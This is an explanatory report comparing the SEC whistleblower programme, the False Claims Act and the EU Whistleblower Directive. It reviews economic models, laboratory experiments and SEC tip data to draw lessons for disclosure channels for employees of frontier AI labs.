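# What whistleblower programme data imply for disclosure channels inside frontier AI labs

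## How the three reporting regimes work

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Governments have long wanted more insiders to do this, because fraud, unsafe products and false accounts are often visible only from inside the organisation responsible. The same problem arises at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A researcher at a lab may know that a model failed a safety test, or that a promised safeguard does not exist, long before an outsider could find out. Whether the researcher reports it depends partly on how much they would suffer for doing so, and on whether they can tell someone able to act.

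Reporting channels for AI labs are too new to have much of a record, but three older regimes in other fields have one, and they encourage insiders to report in different ways. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to large penalties. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive relies on legal protection and on deadlines for answering reports, and does not require payment. The regimes differ on choices that anyone designing a channel for AI labs also faces: how much to pay, whether to accept anonymous reports, how to protect the people who make them, and what a company's contracts may forbid its staff to disclose.

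An internal channel is a route for reporting within the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. An external channel leads to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. A tip is a report submitted to an agency, whether or not it leads to action. A reward is money paid to a whistleblower, normally a share of what the wrongdoer pays (the SEC calls it an award). Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm done to someone for reporting. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism uses only public information.

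### A tip to the SEC

Suppose an engineer at a listed insulin pump maker finds that the pumps fail a safety test and that managers altered the results. The SEC can act if the company told investors that the pumps had passed, since that may break securities law, but it has no power over unsafe pumps as such. The engineer's tip therefore has to be about what the company told investors.

Congress created the reward programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC (2011) adopted the rules for it. An engineer submits a tip through an online portal or on a paper form and, under the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*, must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. According to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*, an engineer who has told a newspaper or another agency must also give the same information directly to the SEC, in good time, to be eligible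 for a reward.

The engineer can report anonymously through a lawyer, but the U.S. Code requires anyone claiming a reward to disclose their identity to the SEC before payment. SEC staff must keep the name confidential unless a public proceeding obliges them to give it to the defendant, though they may share it with prosecutors and other regulators. The information must be original, which means that it comes from the engineer's own knowledge or analysis, that the SEC does not already have it from someone else, and that the engineer did not just take it from the news or a government report. The engineer must also provide it voluntarily, before investigators ask for it.

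If staff investigate and the SEC wins or settles a case, the engineer qualifies for a reward only when the monetary sanctions exceed $1 million. Sanctions include penalties, interest and the repayment of unlawful gains. The SEC must then pay between 10% and 30% of the money it has collected, which can be far less than the sum a court ordered. If the company owes $20 million but pays $5 million, the reward is between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and saved staff a great deal of time, but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order.

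Within the 10–30% range the SEC chooses the percentage, but since December 2020 it has presumed the full 30% when it expects the award to be $5 million or less and the whistleblower's conduct raises no problem. In other cases it weighs how important the information was and how much the person helped. Whistleblowers do not have to report internally first, although doing so can raise the percentage. Unreasonable delay and involvement in the misconduct lower it. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a post for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, counts 65 awards worth over $158 million in fiscal 2026.

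The SEC pays whistleblowers from a special fund of sanctions collected from past violators, and according to its *Whistleblower* page, harmed investors lose nothing by this. The payment doesn't come out of the fine in the whistleblower's own case, but its size still depends on that fine. This will matter a good deal for dangers that lead to no fine.

If the company fires the engineer for going to the SEC, the engineer can sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. But the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not protect an employee who had complained only inside the company. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

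### A sealed suit under the False Claims Act

Now suppose the company sold its pumps to government hospitals and certified that the pumps had passed the test. Its invoices may then be false claims for public money. The engineer can file a qui tam suit, a lawsuit that a private person (the relator) brings on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) traces the False Claims Act to 1863, when Congress worried that suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Congress strengthened the Act in 1986 by raising the damages and the incentives to sue. The reasoning was that private people often know about frauds that the government lacks the information to find.

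Under the U.S. Code, an engineer acting as a relator files a complaint with a court and gives the government substantially all the material evidence. The complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days, and the court can extend the period for good cause. The company does not receive the complaint during this time, so the Justice Department can investigate without the company knowing. The department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the case. If it declines, the engineer may continue alone.

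A company that loses owes up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The relator receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the government intervened and 25–30% if it declined. If the government lost $10 million on the pumps, triple damages would be $30 million, and the engineer would receive $4.5–7.5 million in an intervened case or $7.5–9 million in a declined one, before counting penalties. These figures are rough upper limits, since the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes settlements with lower multiples for companies that cooperated. The larger share in declined cases makes some sense as pay for the extra work and risk of continuing alone, which may include paying the company's legal fees if the suit is clearly frivolous.

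Several rules discourage people from suing over other people's discoveries or their own misdeeds. Once one relator has filed, only the government can bring another suit on the same facts. A court will normally dismiss a suit that repeats what the news media or a federal report has already made public, unless the relator was an original source of the information. A court can cut the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. The government can also settle or dismiss the case over the relator's objection, once the relator has had the chance of a hearing.

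The seal keeps the case secret only temporarily. When it lifts, the court file normally names the relator, which is how Dey and colleagues identified about 1,600 employees who had sued. Anyone thinking of filing has to expect that future employers can identify them the same way.

The remedies for retaliation resemble those for SEC whistleblowers: reinstatement, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. But they reach further in one respect, because the U.S. Code protects employees, contractors and agents for lawful "efforts to stop 1 or more violations" of the Act. That wording is broad enough to include an engineer who has reported only to a manager. The qui tam provisions do not mention NDAs, so courts have had to decide what happens when a relator takes confidential documents.

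In 2024 a Florida district court ruled qui tam suits unconstitutional because relators exercise a power that only properly appointed federal officers may hold. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that an appeals court threw out that ruling on 1 September 2026 and sent two further constitutional arguments back to the lower court. Qui tam suits continue, but three Supreme Court justices have invited challenges to them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*. A legislature that copied the model for AI would therefore be adopting one whose future is a little uncertain.

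### Three routes under the EU Directive

If the engineer works at a factory in the European Union, the report can be about the unsafe pumps themselves, because *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers product safety, among other fields. The Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, and states have done so in different ways and at different speeds.

The engineer can begin with an internal channel, which every company with 50 or more workers must have. The company must acknowledge the report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the engineer what it has done or plans to do. Member states are supposed to encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the problem and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but the engineer may go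 straight to the public authority that handles such reports. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

Going public is the third route, and the Directive protects it only under certain conditions. The engineer qualifies after reporting to the authority, with or without an internal report first, if no appropriate action follows in the time allowed. The engineer also qualifies without reporting to anyone first if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. For someone worried about that kind of damage, this may be the most interesting provision in the three regimes. Two further grounds are a risk of retaliation for going to the authority and a low prospect that the authority will deal with the breach, perhaps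 because it is colluding with the company. The American statutes contain no comparable rule for going public.

Every route has a reasonable-belief standard, which means the engineer must reasonably believe what they report but is still protected if it proves wrong. Anyone who knowingly reports something false faces penalties.

The protection extends to contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and trainees, and to colleagues or relatives who might suffer for the report. The European Union requires member states to prohibit retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. It also reverses the burden of proof. Ordinarily a dismissed worker might have to prove that the report was the reason, which is hard when the employer controls the evidence and can point to poor performance. Under the EU rules, the worker has to show only that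 they made a report and suffered some harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

Each state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously and is later identified keeps full protection. Anyone who receives a report must keep the reporter's identity confidential, except in some investigations and court proceedings.

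No contract can waive these rights. A person who had reasonable grounds to think a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a secrecy agreement or disclosing trade secrets. The Directive does not require member states to pay rewards, though they may offer financial help during legal proceedings.

| Regime | Reward | Anonymity | Protection from retaliation | NDAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
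| SEC programme | 10–30% of money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Available through a lawyer until payment | Lawsuit for reinstatement, double back pay and costs; requires a report to the SEC | Rule 21F-17 forbids using them to block contact with the SEC |
| False Claims Act | 15–25% if the government intervenes, 25–30% if it declines | Secrecy only while the seal lasts | Lawsuit for reinstatement, double back pay and costs; includes other efforts to stop a violation | No clause in the qui tam provisions |
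| EU Directive | No duty to pay | Each state decides whether recipients must accept anonymous reports | Burden of proof on the employer; interim relief and full compensation | No waiver of rights; no liability for disclosures reasonably thought necessary |

### Which wrongs count

The engineer's case was easy because the company had lied. It would be harder if the pumps passed every required test and the company had told nobody anything false, but the engineer believed the tests missed a fault that could kill people. The SEC would have no misled investors to protect and the government would have paid no false claim, so both American regimes would probably be of no use, however serious the fault.

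The Directive is somewhat broader. It counts as a breach any act that is unlawful under the EU rules it covers or that defeats their purpose, so the engineer could argue that selling the pumps defeats the purpose of product-safety law. It also covers reasonable suspicions about future breaches that are very probable. Its fields include financial services, transport, the environment, nuclear safety, food, public health, consumer protection and data privacy, and later EU laws have added to the list. It leaves classified information and national security to the member states. The conduct must still break an EU rule or defeat its purpose. All three regimes depend mainly on a breach of law, but a worker at an AI lab may be alarmed by something that no law yet forbids.

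### The missing figure

The regimes leave different records. The SEC publishes totals but keeps the tips confidential, and Dey and colleagues note that researchers have usually had to rely on cases that reached the press or a federal workplace agency. Qui tam suits leave court files, which let the same researchers examine more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. But an engineer who complains to a manager, gets nowhere and gives up leaves no court file. Under the Directive, states submit yearly figures on reports to authorities only if they hold those figures centrally, and they need not submit a count of internal reports.

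Court files can show who sued, what they alleged and what became of them. To learn whether a larger reward would have brought more people forward, researchers need something like a natural experiment, in which a change affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. An appeals-court ruling that raises relators' likely payments in only some parts of the United States comes close. In laboratory experiments, researchers can create the wrongdoing and so know exactly how much goes unreported, but the sums are small and nobody's career is at stake. Interviews and case histories are the most informative about motives and the personal toll of reporting, but they come mostly from people who did speak up.

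Outside the laboratory, all of this evidence lacks the same number: how much wrongdoing there was to report. Write *W* for the number of wrongs, *r* for the share that some insider reports, and *M* for mistaken or invented reports. If each reported wrong produces one tip, the number of tips is

*T* = *rW* + *M*.

An agency sees only *T*, the number of tips it receives. Imagine 100 frauds of which insiders report 20%, giving 20 genuine tips. A new reward doubles the reporting rate to 40%, and the fear of exposure halves the number of frauds to 50. The agency still gets 20 genuine tips, so it can't tell from the count that fraud has fallen. A rise in tips is also ambiguous, since it could mean that insiders are more willing to report, that there is more fraud, or that more of the tips are baseless.

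The same gap affects studies of who exposes wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more than obvious watchdogs such as auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could gain money by doing so. But the sample could not include frauds that nobody exposed, and employees may have known about many of those and kept quiet.

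Researchers can sometimes estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's former clients suddenly came under much closer scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to surface. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, comparing the two groups' detection rates shows how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses. For instance, if closer scrutiny finds fraud at nine companies in a hundred and ordinary scrutiny finds it at three, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third, since the closer scrutiny will have missed some frauds too. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities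 fraud in a given year.

That estimate covers detection by anyone, not only whistleblowers, and it required a legal definition of fraud and a shock that opened many companies to inspection at once. Neither has so far existed for dangerous conduct at AI labs, which are few in number, and some of that conduct is legal. If a lab's hotline receives no reports for a year, outsiders can't tell whether the lab is safe or its staff are afraid to report.

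## Models of the decision to report, and laboratory tests

An insider who knows of wrongdoing has reasons to report it and reasons to keep quiet, and economists have tried to put both on one scale. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, gives a short version for qui tam suits. A whistleblower and their lawyer sue if the chance of winning, times their share, times the amount recovered, is greater than their private costs. Two changes make this useful for other channels. Some people value having reported whether or not anyone pays them, and retaliation is a risk, so its cost depends on how likely it is. A person then reports when

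*v* + *p* × *s* × *F* > *q* × *L* + *C*.

Here *v* is moral satisfaction, measured as the money the person would give up for it. *p* is the chance that the report leads to a reward, *s* is the whistleblower's share, and *F* is the sanction the wrongdoer pays. *q* is how much reporting raises the chance of retaliation, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *C* is all other losses from reporting, such as legal fees, lost friendships and months of worry.

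The four design choices affect different terms in the model. A more generous reward raises *s*, but the reporter receives it only if a fine is imposed. Anonymity mainly lowers *q*, because a manager who doesn't know who reported can't single that person out for punishment. It may also lower *p* if investigators can't ask the reporter follow-up questions. Legal protection lowers *L* through reinstatement and back pay, and also lowers *q* if employers fear a lawsuit. An NDA raises *C*, since the reporter may need a lawyer or have to pay damages, and limits on NDAs reduce it.

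Experimenters can separate anonymity from legal protection. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) describes a laboratory game in which some employees had immunity, which set *L* to zero because the manager could not take their money after a report. Others had anonymity, which left *L* unchanged but lowered *q*, because the manager had to decide how far to cooperate with them without knowing whether they had reported.

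### A worked example

Suppose that reporting costs a relator $6,500 a year in lost earnings for 20 years. Money lost in the distant future matters less than money lost now, so economists discount it. At 3% a year, the whole loss is worth

*L* = $6,500 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) / 0.03 ≈ $97,000

today. Suppose also that the company would pay $2 million, that the relator's share is 20%, and that the suit has a 35% chance of success. The expected reward is 0.35 × 0.20 × $2 million = $140,000. (The $6,500 and the $140,000 are close to what researchers have estimated for real whistleblowers.) Leaving other costs aside, that covers the loss even if the loss is certain and the relator takes no satisfaction in reporting.

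If the share is halved to 10%, the expected reward falls to $70,000, which is $27,000 less than the expected loss. The relator will then stay silent unless reporting is worth at least that much to them for its own sake. But if anonymity also halves the chance of the loss, the expected loss falls to about $48,000 and the smaller reward is enough. So a designer who can't pay more can sometimes get the same report by protecting relators better.

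The expected reward makes the relator's position look safer than it is. The relator has a 35% chance of receiving $400,000 and a 65% chance of losing $97,000 and receiving no payment. Leder-Luis assumes a risk-neutral whistleblower, meaning someone who cares only about the average outcome, but most people with a mortgage are not risk-neutral. For them, dependable protection is probably worth more than a reward of the same expected value.

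The example also depends on how long the relator had left to work. If retirement were three years away, the same annual loss would be worth only about $18,000. For this reason, *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) suggests that young staff at a start-up may need larger rewards than older workers about to retire from a car manufacturer, even for the same information. Givati adds that the award rules of the SEC and the US tax agency, the IRS, don't take into account what the whistleblower stands to lose.

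### How large a reward should be

The inequality applies to one person deciding whether to report, whereas a government aims to make lawbreaking unprofitable at the lowest cost. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) models the government's problem. The model's main features are that whistleblowers suffer personal losses and that a reward may tempt people to invent reports.

A simplified version shows how the two interact. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking the law, *h* the chance that it pays the sanction if it does, and *f* the chance that it pays the sanction even though it obeyed the law, because a false report succeeded. Breaking the law doesn't pay when

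(*h* − *f*) × *F* > *G*.

Deterrence depends on the gap between *h* and *f*, because a company that will be fined either way has no reason to give up the profit from breaking the law. If that profit is $2 million and the fine is $10 million, the gap must be more than 20 percentage points for the company to obey. It obeys if 25% of violators (*h*) and no innocent companies (*f*) are fined. If false reports lead to fines for 10% of innocent companies, the gap shrinks to 15 points and breaking the law becomes profitable.

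Givati argues for responding to the risk of false reports by raising rewards rather than cutting them. A larger reward brings in more reports of both kinds, but disproportionately more true ones, so the gap between them widens again. That seems right as long as a true report is much more likely to succeed than a false one. If an agency could barely tell them apart, a larger reward would attract both about equally and the argument would fail.

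Givati's model also implies that minor offences can need larger rewards than serious ones. If the fine in the example were $4 million, the gap would have to exceed 50 points, and the agency would need far more reports to reach it. Existing programmes instead pay a share of the sanction, so their rewards are smallest for minor offences.

Beri and Baker (2026) point out in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the reward must also be less than the sanction. Otherwise the whistleblower and the company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the difference.

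Beri and Baker are not very worried about false tips, because only successful false tips weaken deterrence in Givati's model. Engstrom's *Whither Whistleblowing?* (2014) gives a reason to worry about the number of false tips too. An agency with a fixed budget that receives more tips must either ignore some or spend less time on each. Its decisions become less accurate, so more whistleblowing could weaken deterrence. Engstrom calls the assumption behind this argument plausible but "by no means ironclad".

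Penalties for false reports are one remedy. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher sanctions against people who make fraudulent reports. Their model depends on accurate courts, and they think reward programmes are not viable where courts make many mistakes and protection is weak. Tougher sanctions also raise *C* in the inequality for honest people who fear that a court will punish them by mistake.

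All these calculations treat the sanction as a fair measure of what a report is worth, and Leder-Luis shows why it may not be. A relator receives a share of the money already lost, but much of the public benefit comes from preventing future fraud. Stopping a small fraud that would have continued for decades is very valuable, but it produces a small recovery and therefore a small reward. The mismatch would be greatest for a danger that has not yet done any damage.

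Rewards can also harm people who never see any wrongdoing. In *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, De Mot and Mungan (2024) model employers who sometimes choose between applicants based on who is less likely to report them rather than who would do the job better. The best reward must then account for the lost productivity.

### Why people report, and whom they tell

Two people can value reporting equally for different reasons. In 2009 the economists Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed that the best whistleblower policy depends on those reasons. Beri and Baker use this result to argue that designers need evidence about motives in addition to theory.

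If the insulin pump engineer wants the pumps fixed, *v* is worth something only when the agency acts, so a record of ignored tips will discourage them from reporting. An engineer who mainly wants a clear conscience may get it from telling the agency, and will report even if the agency seldom follows up. One who wants to hurt a manager will value a heavier fine for its own sake, and the agency has more reason to check what they say. In *Corporate Virtue*, Arce uses a model in which behaviour evolves over time and likewise finds that the extent of violations depends partly on the whistleblower's motive.

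Rewards can also change whom people tell. Iwasaki (2025) models an employee who can report internally, which may prevent an offence, or wait and report the offence to an agency for a reward. As the external reward increases from zero, internal reporting at first becomes more likely, presumably because a manager who fears an external report has more reason to listen to an internal one. Beyond a certain point, further increases make internal reporting less likely, until it stops altogether.

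The decline occurs because a successful internal report eliminates the reward. If the manager drops the plan, there is no offence and nobody pays a fine. But the employee avoids the distress of seeing the offence happen and having to report it externally. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, a summary of the same model, explains that some employees value this more than a modest reward. When the reward is very large, most would lose too much by speaking up early. A legislature therefore has to weigh deterrence, which large external rewards strengthen, against prevention, which they can weaken. Prevention should count for more when no later fine can put the harm right.

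### Hiding a tip among other inspections

If an agency inspects a company only after a tip, the inspection reveals that someone has talked, even if the agency keeps that person's name secret. When only three people knew about the problem, the manager can punish all three.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) models the decision to report as a game between an agency, a manager and an employee. The manager can threaten to retaliate against the employee if the agency intervenes. The more closely the agency's actions follow what the employee tells it, the more effective that threat becomes. The agency can therefore protect reporters by sometimes inspecting without a tip and sometimes doing nothing after receiving one.

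Suppose the manager will punish the employee after any inspection, and the agency inspects 90% of the time after a tip and 5% of the time without one. Reporting then raises the chance of punishment by 85 percentage points. If punishment costs the employee $97,000, reporting adds about $82,000 to their expected loss. If the agency instead inspected 60% of the time after a tip and 40% of the time without one, reporting would add only 20 points, or about $19,000. The threat of punishment would deter reporting much less, because the employee would face a 40% chance of punishment even if they stayed silent.

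To provide this protection, the agency in the second case fails to act on 40% of tips and carries out many inspections without a particular reason. The employee who wanted the pumps fixed will also find reporting less worthwhile. Still, the argument supports routine inspections, because an agency that visits every company from time to time gives its informants cover that an agency acting only on complaints can't provide.

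### Experiments on rewards and public judgement

Laboratory experiments can test parts of these models. In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) ran a game in which one participant could gain money in a way that made the others' payoffs more unequal, and a report led to punishment and restored the original payoffs. Rewards for reporting and fines for keeping silent both increased the number of reports. More surprisingly, so did a simple command to report. Since a command carries no reward or penalty, it presumably works by changing what people think they ought to do.

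Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, added judgement by strangers to the experiment. Their 471 participants came from a student pool at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, and the rest played members of the public. After team tasks meant to create loyalty within each firm, the manager could double a shared fund by breaking the law, which would cost six members of the public $1 each. The employees would get part of the gain.

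Each employee had to decide in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back. The researchers varied three things. Some employees would receive $5 for reporting, leaving them $2.50 better off. In some sessions, the public could send a reporter a smiling, frowning or neutral face. In some sessions, the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money, and in others only that the manager might break the law.

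| Did the public know about its losses? | Could the public send faces? | Employees willing to report, no reward | Employees willing to report, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward increased willingness to report by an average of 36 percentage points when the public did not know about its losses and 21 points when it did. These are large effects for a net gain of $2.50. Still, between 9% and 23% of employees were willing to report at their own expense, so *v* was above zero for some of them.

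Public judgement lowered reporting by about 15 points when the public did not know about the harm, and raised it by about 16 points when the public did. Butler and colleagues suggest that employees expected strangers to see them as snitches in the first case and as heroes in the second. The increase came entirely from the sessions with rewards, and the chance of public approval made no significant difference without a reward.

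This result suggests that hiding a reporter's name from the public should help when the harm is technical or hard to see, but could remove an incentive to report when people understand that they are the victims. A channel that lets reporters choose whether to reveal themselves would work without anyone having to guess which situation applies.

The individual percentages are rough, since each comes from only 20 to 34 employees. The experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence. Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law, and although fewer did so when employees could earn rewards, the difference was not statistically significant.

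### Protection and false claims

Rewards are expensive and politically awkward, so it matters whether protection alone can deter misbehaviour. *Whistleblower Protection*, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, tested this in a laboratory game with employers, employees and a prosecutor. Protection led to more reports of misbehaviour, but some had no merit. These reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which undermined the expected improvement in deterrence.

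A wrongdoer cares about the chance of a report multiplied by the chance that somebody investigates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection raises the chance of a report from 40% to 60%, but many of the added reports are weak and the chance that any report is investigated falls from 80% to 50%. The overall chance of an investigation then falls slightly, from 32% to 30%, even though reports have become half again as likely. Engstrom's worry about overloaded agencies therefore applies to protection as much as to money. The example also counts against Beri and Baker's view that failed false tips do little harm, because such tips can make investigators take true ones less seriously.

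The consequences of a report also affect whether people make one. In the experiment behind *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), misconduct spread quickly among participants when there was no reporting system or nobody used it. When punishment was severe and certain, participants were willing to report and misconduct fell substantially. The paper advises compliance managers that companies which preach zero tolerance should practise it, because otherwise they may make things worse.

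Protection may also be worth more to senior staff than to other insiders. Engstrom notes that senior staff tend to have the best information about wrongdoing but often have skills specific to one firm or industry, so they would find it hard to start again elsewhere. An agency that wants better tips, not just more of them, might therefore do well to strengthen protection before it raises rewards.

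### Does payment crowd out conscience?

The inequality assumes that a reward simply adds to moral satisfaction. Crowding out is the possibility that it doesn't: payment may weaken the moral motive, so that a person who would have reported out of duty begins to treat the matter as a transaction. If the offer of money lowers moral satisfaction from *v* to *v′*, the reward makes reporting more attractive only when

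*p* × *s* × *F* > *v* − *v′*.

Suppose that an employee's moral satisfaction from reporting is worth $30,000, and that the prospect of payment reduces it to $10,000. An expected reward of $15,000 would not make up for the $20,000 lost, so this person would be less likely to report than with no reward. An expected reward of $140,000 would far outweigh the loss. Crowding out is thus mainly an argument against small rewards. Engstrom likewise concludes that it sets a minimum below which a reward costs money without increasing the number of reports, and may even reduce it.

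Some evidence fits this pattern. Engstrom reports that a survey experiment by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010), which compared rewards, liabilities, duties and protections, found that low payments suppressed moral motivation. When respondents thought the misconduct was not very serious and the reward was low, they were less willing to report than respondents who were offered nothing. Engstrom's explanation is that a small payment devalues the act and also suggests that the offence is minor. Something similar could happen under the SEC programme when sanctions might fall below the $1 million threshold, because an employee who has heard about large awards can then expect little or nothing.

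By contrast, Schmolke and Utikal found that even modest rewards increased reporting. Butler and colleagues describe a 2013 tax evasion experiment by Breuer in which rewards had a strong positive effect, with little sign of crowding out. In their own experiment, Butler and colleagues expected rewards to reduce the value of public approval, since a paid whistleblower might look greedy. Instead, when the public knew about the harm, approval raised reporting by 36 points among employees who could earn a reward and had no significant effect among those who could not.

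But the table also shows that employees were about as willing to report with the reward (21%) as without it (23%) when the public knew it was being harmed and had no way to respond. That should worry anyone designing rewards for safety reports. Butler and colleagues think the visible harm may have given employees a stronger moral motive, which the money then displaced. They also suggest that refusing the money let employees prove their loyalty to the firm. They did not design the experiment to distinguish between these explanations, and with 22 and 24 employees in the two groups, the result could also be due to chance.

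If the moral explanation is right, crowding out would be strongest where victims are easy to identify. Engstrom reached a similar view by argument, suggesting that rewards may work least well for workplace safety, where the victims are few and known, and better for tax or securities fraud, where the loss is spread over many strangers.

Beri and Baker write that rewards make people more likely to report and that the experimental evidence on crowding out is mixed. They cite a 2023 version of Wallmeier and Promann's paper, whose own experiment tested protection, not rewards. They conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. That looks right for large rewards, because most of the negative results involve small payments. The case for a token payment is much weaker, and a designer who can afford only that might do better to offer no reward and spend the money on protection.

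### Small stakes and real careers

The employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment risked $2.50. The relator in the worked example risked $97,000, nearly 40,000 times as much, and there is no reason to think people respond to both amounts in the same way. A person might give up $2.50 for the pleasure of punishing a cheat but keep quiet when their home is at stake. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how strong moral motives are at work. They could also understate it, because real wrongdoing can kill people, while the wrongdoing in the experiment only took a dollar from a fellow student.

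The games also leave out most of what makes retaliation frightening. Sessions in Santa Barbara lasted 60 to 90 minutes and participants never learned each other's names. No manager could write a bad reference or warn other companies in the industry. A report led automatically to a penalty and a fixed payment, so employees did not have to wait years to learn whether an agency believed them. In the inequality, *p* was 100%, *q* was zero, and the only cost was a small fee that everyone knew in advance.

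Loyalty was also weak. The team tasks did have an effect. In a later game where people chose how much effort to make for their group, on a scale from 110 to 170, members of firms averaged 123.7 and members of the public 119.3. That difference is small compared with what years of shared work, friendship and company stock might produce. Repeated contact may also change the results. Butler and colleagues cite a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017) in which rewards and amnesty for whistleblowers strongly deterred illegal deals between strangers, but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, as most employees do.

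Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, compare economic games, written scenarios, people's memories of their own experiences, and staged situations in which participants witness apparent wrongdoing, and find that each method has different strengths and weaknesses. A scenario can describe the end of a career, but respondents don't risk their own jobs and may give the answer that makes them look good. Memories involve real careers, but people may have come to remember their own conduct more favourably over time.

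Experiments are best at comparing conditions within the same game. They suggest that rewards usually increase reporting, that public opinion can help or hurt, and that weak claims can undermine protection. The 36-point effect of a $5 reward does not predict how many engineers would risk their careers for a share of a fine.

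## What SEC and Justice Department figures show

The SEC and Justice Department figures cover people who risked their careers for real money, unlike the players in laboratory games. But the agencies publish these figures to account for their own work, and a few unusual people and cases can change the totals a great deal.

### Two people and 33,000 tips

The number of tips to the SEC's whistleblower programme rose by 6,032 between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023 (the fiscal year ends on 30 September). That increase was larger than the total for any full year from 2012 to 2019, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes legal commentary. By fiscal 2025 the agency was receiving about 27,000 tips a year.

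Two people account for much of the recent growth in tips. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), they sent nearly 7,000 tips in 2023 and over 14,000 in 2024. The SEC attributes about 12,000 of the 2025 tips to the same pair. The table shows the counts without their tips. Its figures for 2021 to 2023 come from a letter the SEC (2024) sent to Senator Charles Grassley.

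| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two serial filers | Awards | Awards per 1,000 tips | Awards per 1,000 tips, without the serial filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | – | 114 | 9.3 | – |
| 2022 | 12,322 | – | 103 | 8.4 | – |
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 11,400 | 68 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | about 11,000 | 47 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

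*Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, a note by the law firm Carlton Fields, suggests from the flat figures for 2023 and 2024 that the programme was levelling off. But the following year, tips from everyone except the two serial filers rose by more than a third. Some of that increase could come from new serial filers who submit fewer tips than those two.

The pair's tips probably distort the SEC's breakdowns as well. The share of tips alleging market manipulation rose from 24% in 2023 to 37% in 2024, when the pair submitted the most, and fell to 28% in 2025. In 2024 South Carolina sent more tips than California, Texas or New York, which would be odd if tips came from a cross-section of American employees.

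Most people who received awards in 2025 had sent their tips years earlier, because the SEC has to investigate, win or settle the case and then consider applications before it pays anyone. The year's awards per thousand tips therefore don't give the odds that a tip earns a reward. If all 48 recipients had reported in 2021, the rate would be 3.9 per thousand instead of 1.8. A tip can also be useful without earning anything, such as when the SEC stops a fraud but imposes less than $1 million in sanctions. An engineer deciding whether to report would want to know the odds for a detailed, first-hand tip about a large company. Those may be much better than the average, but the SEC doesn't publish them in its annual reports.

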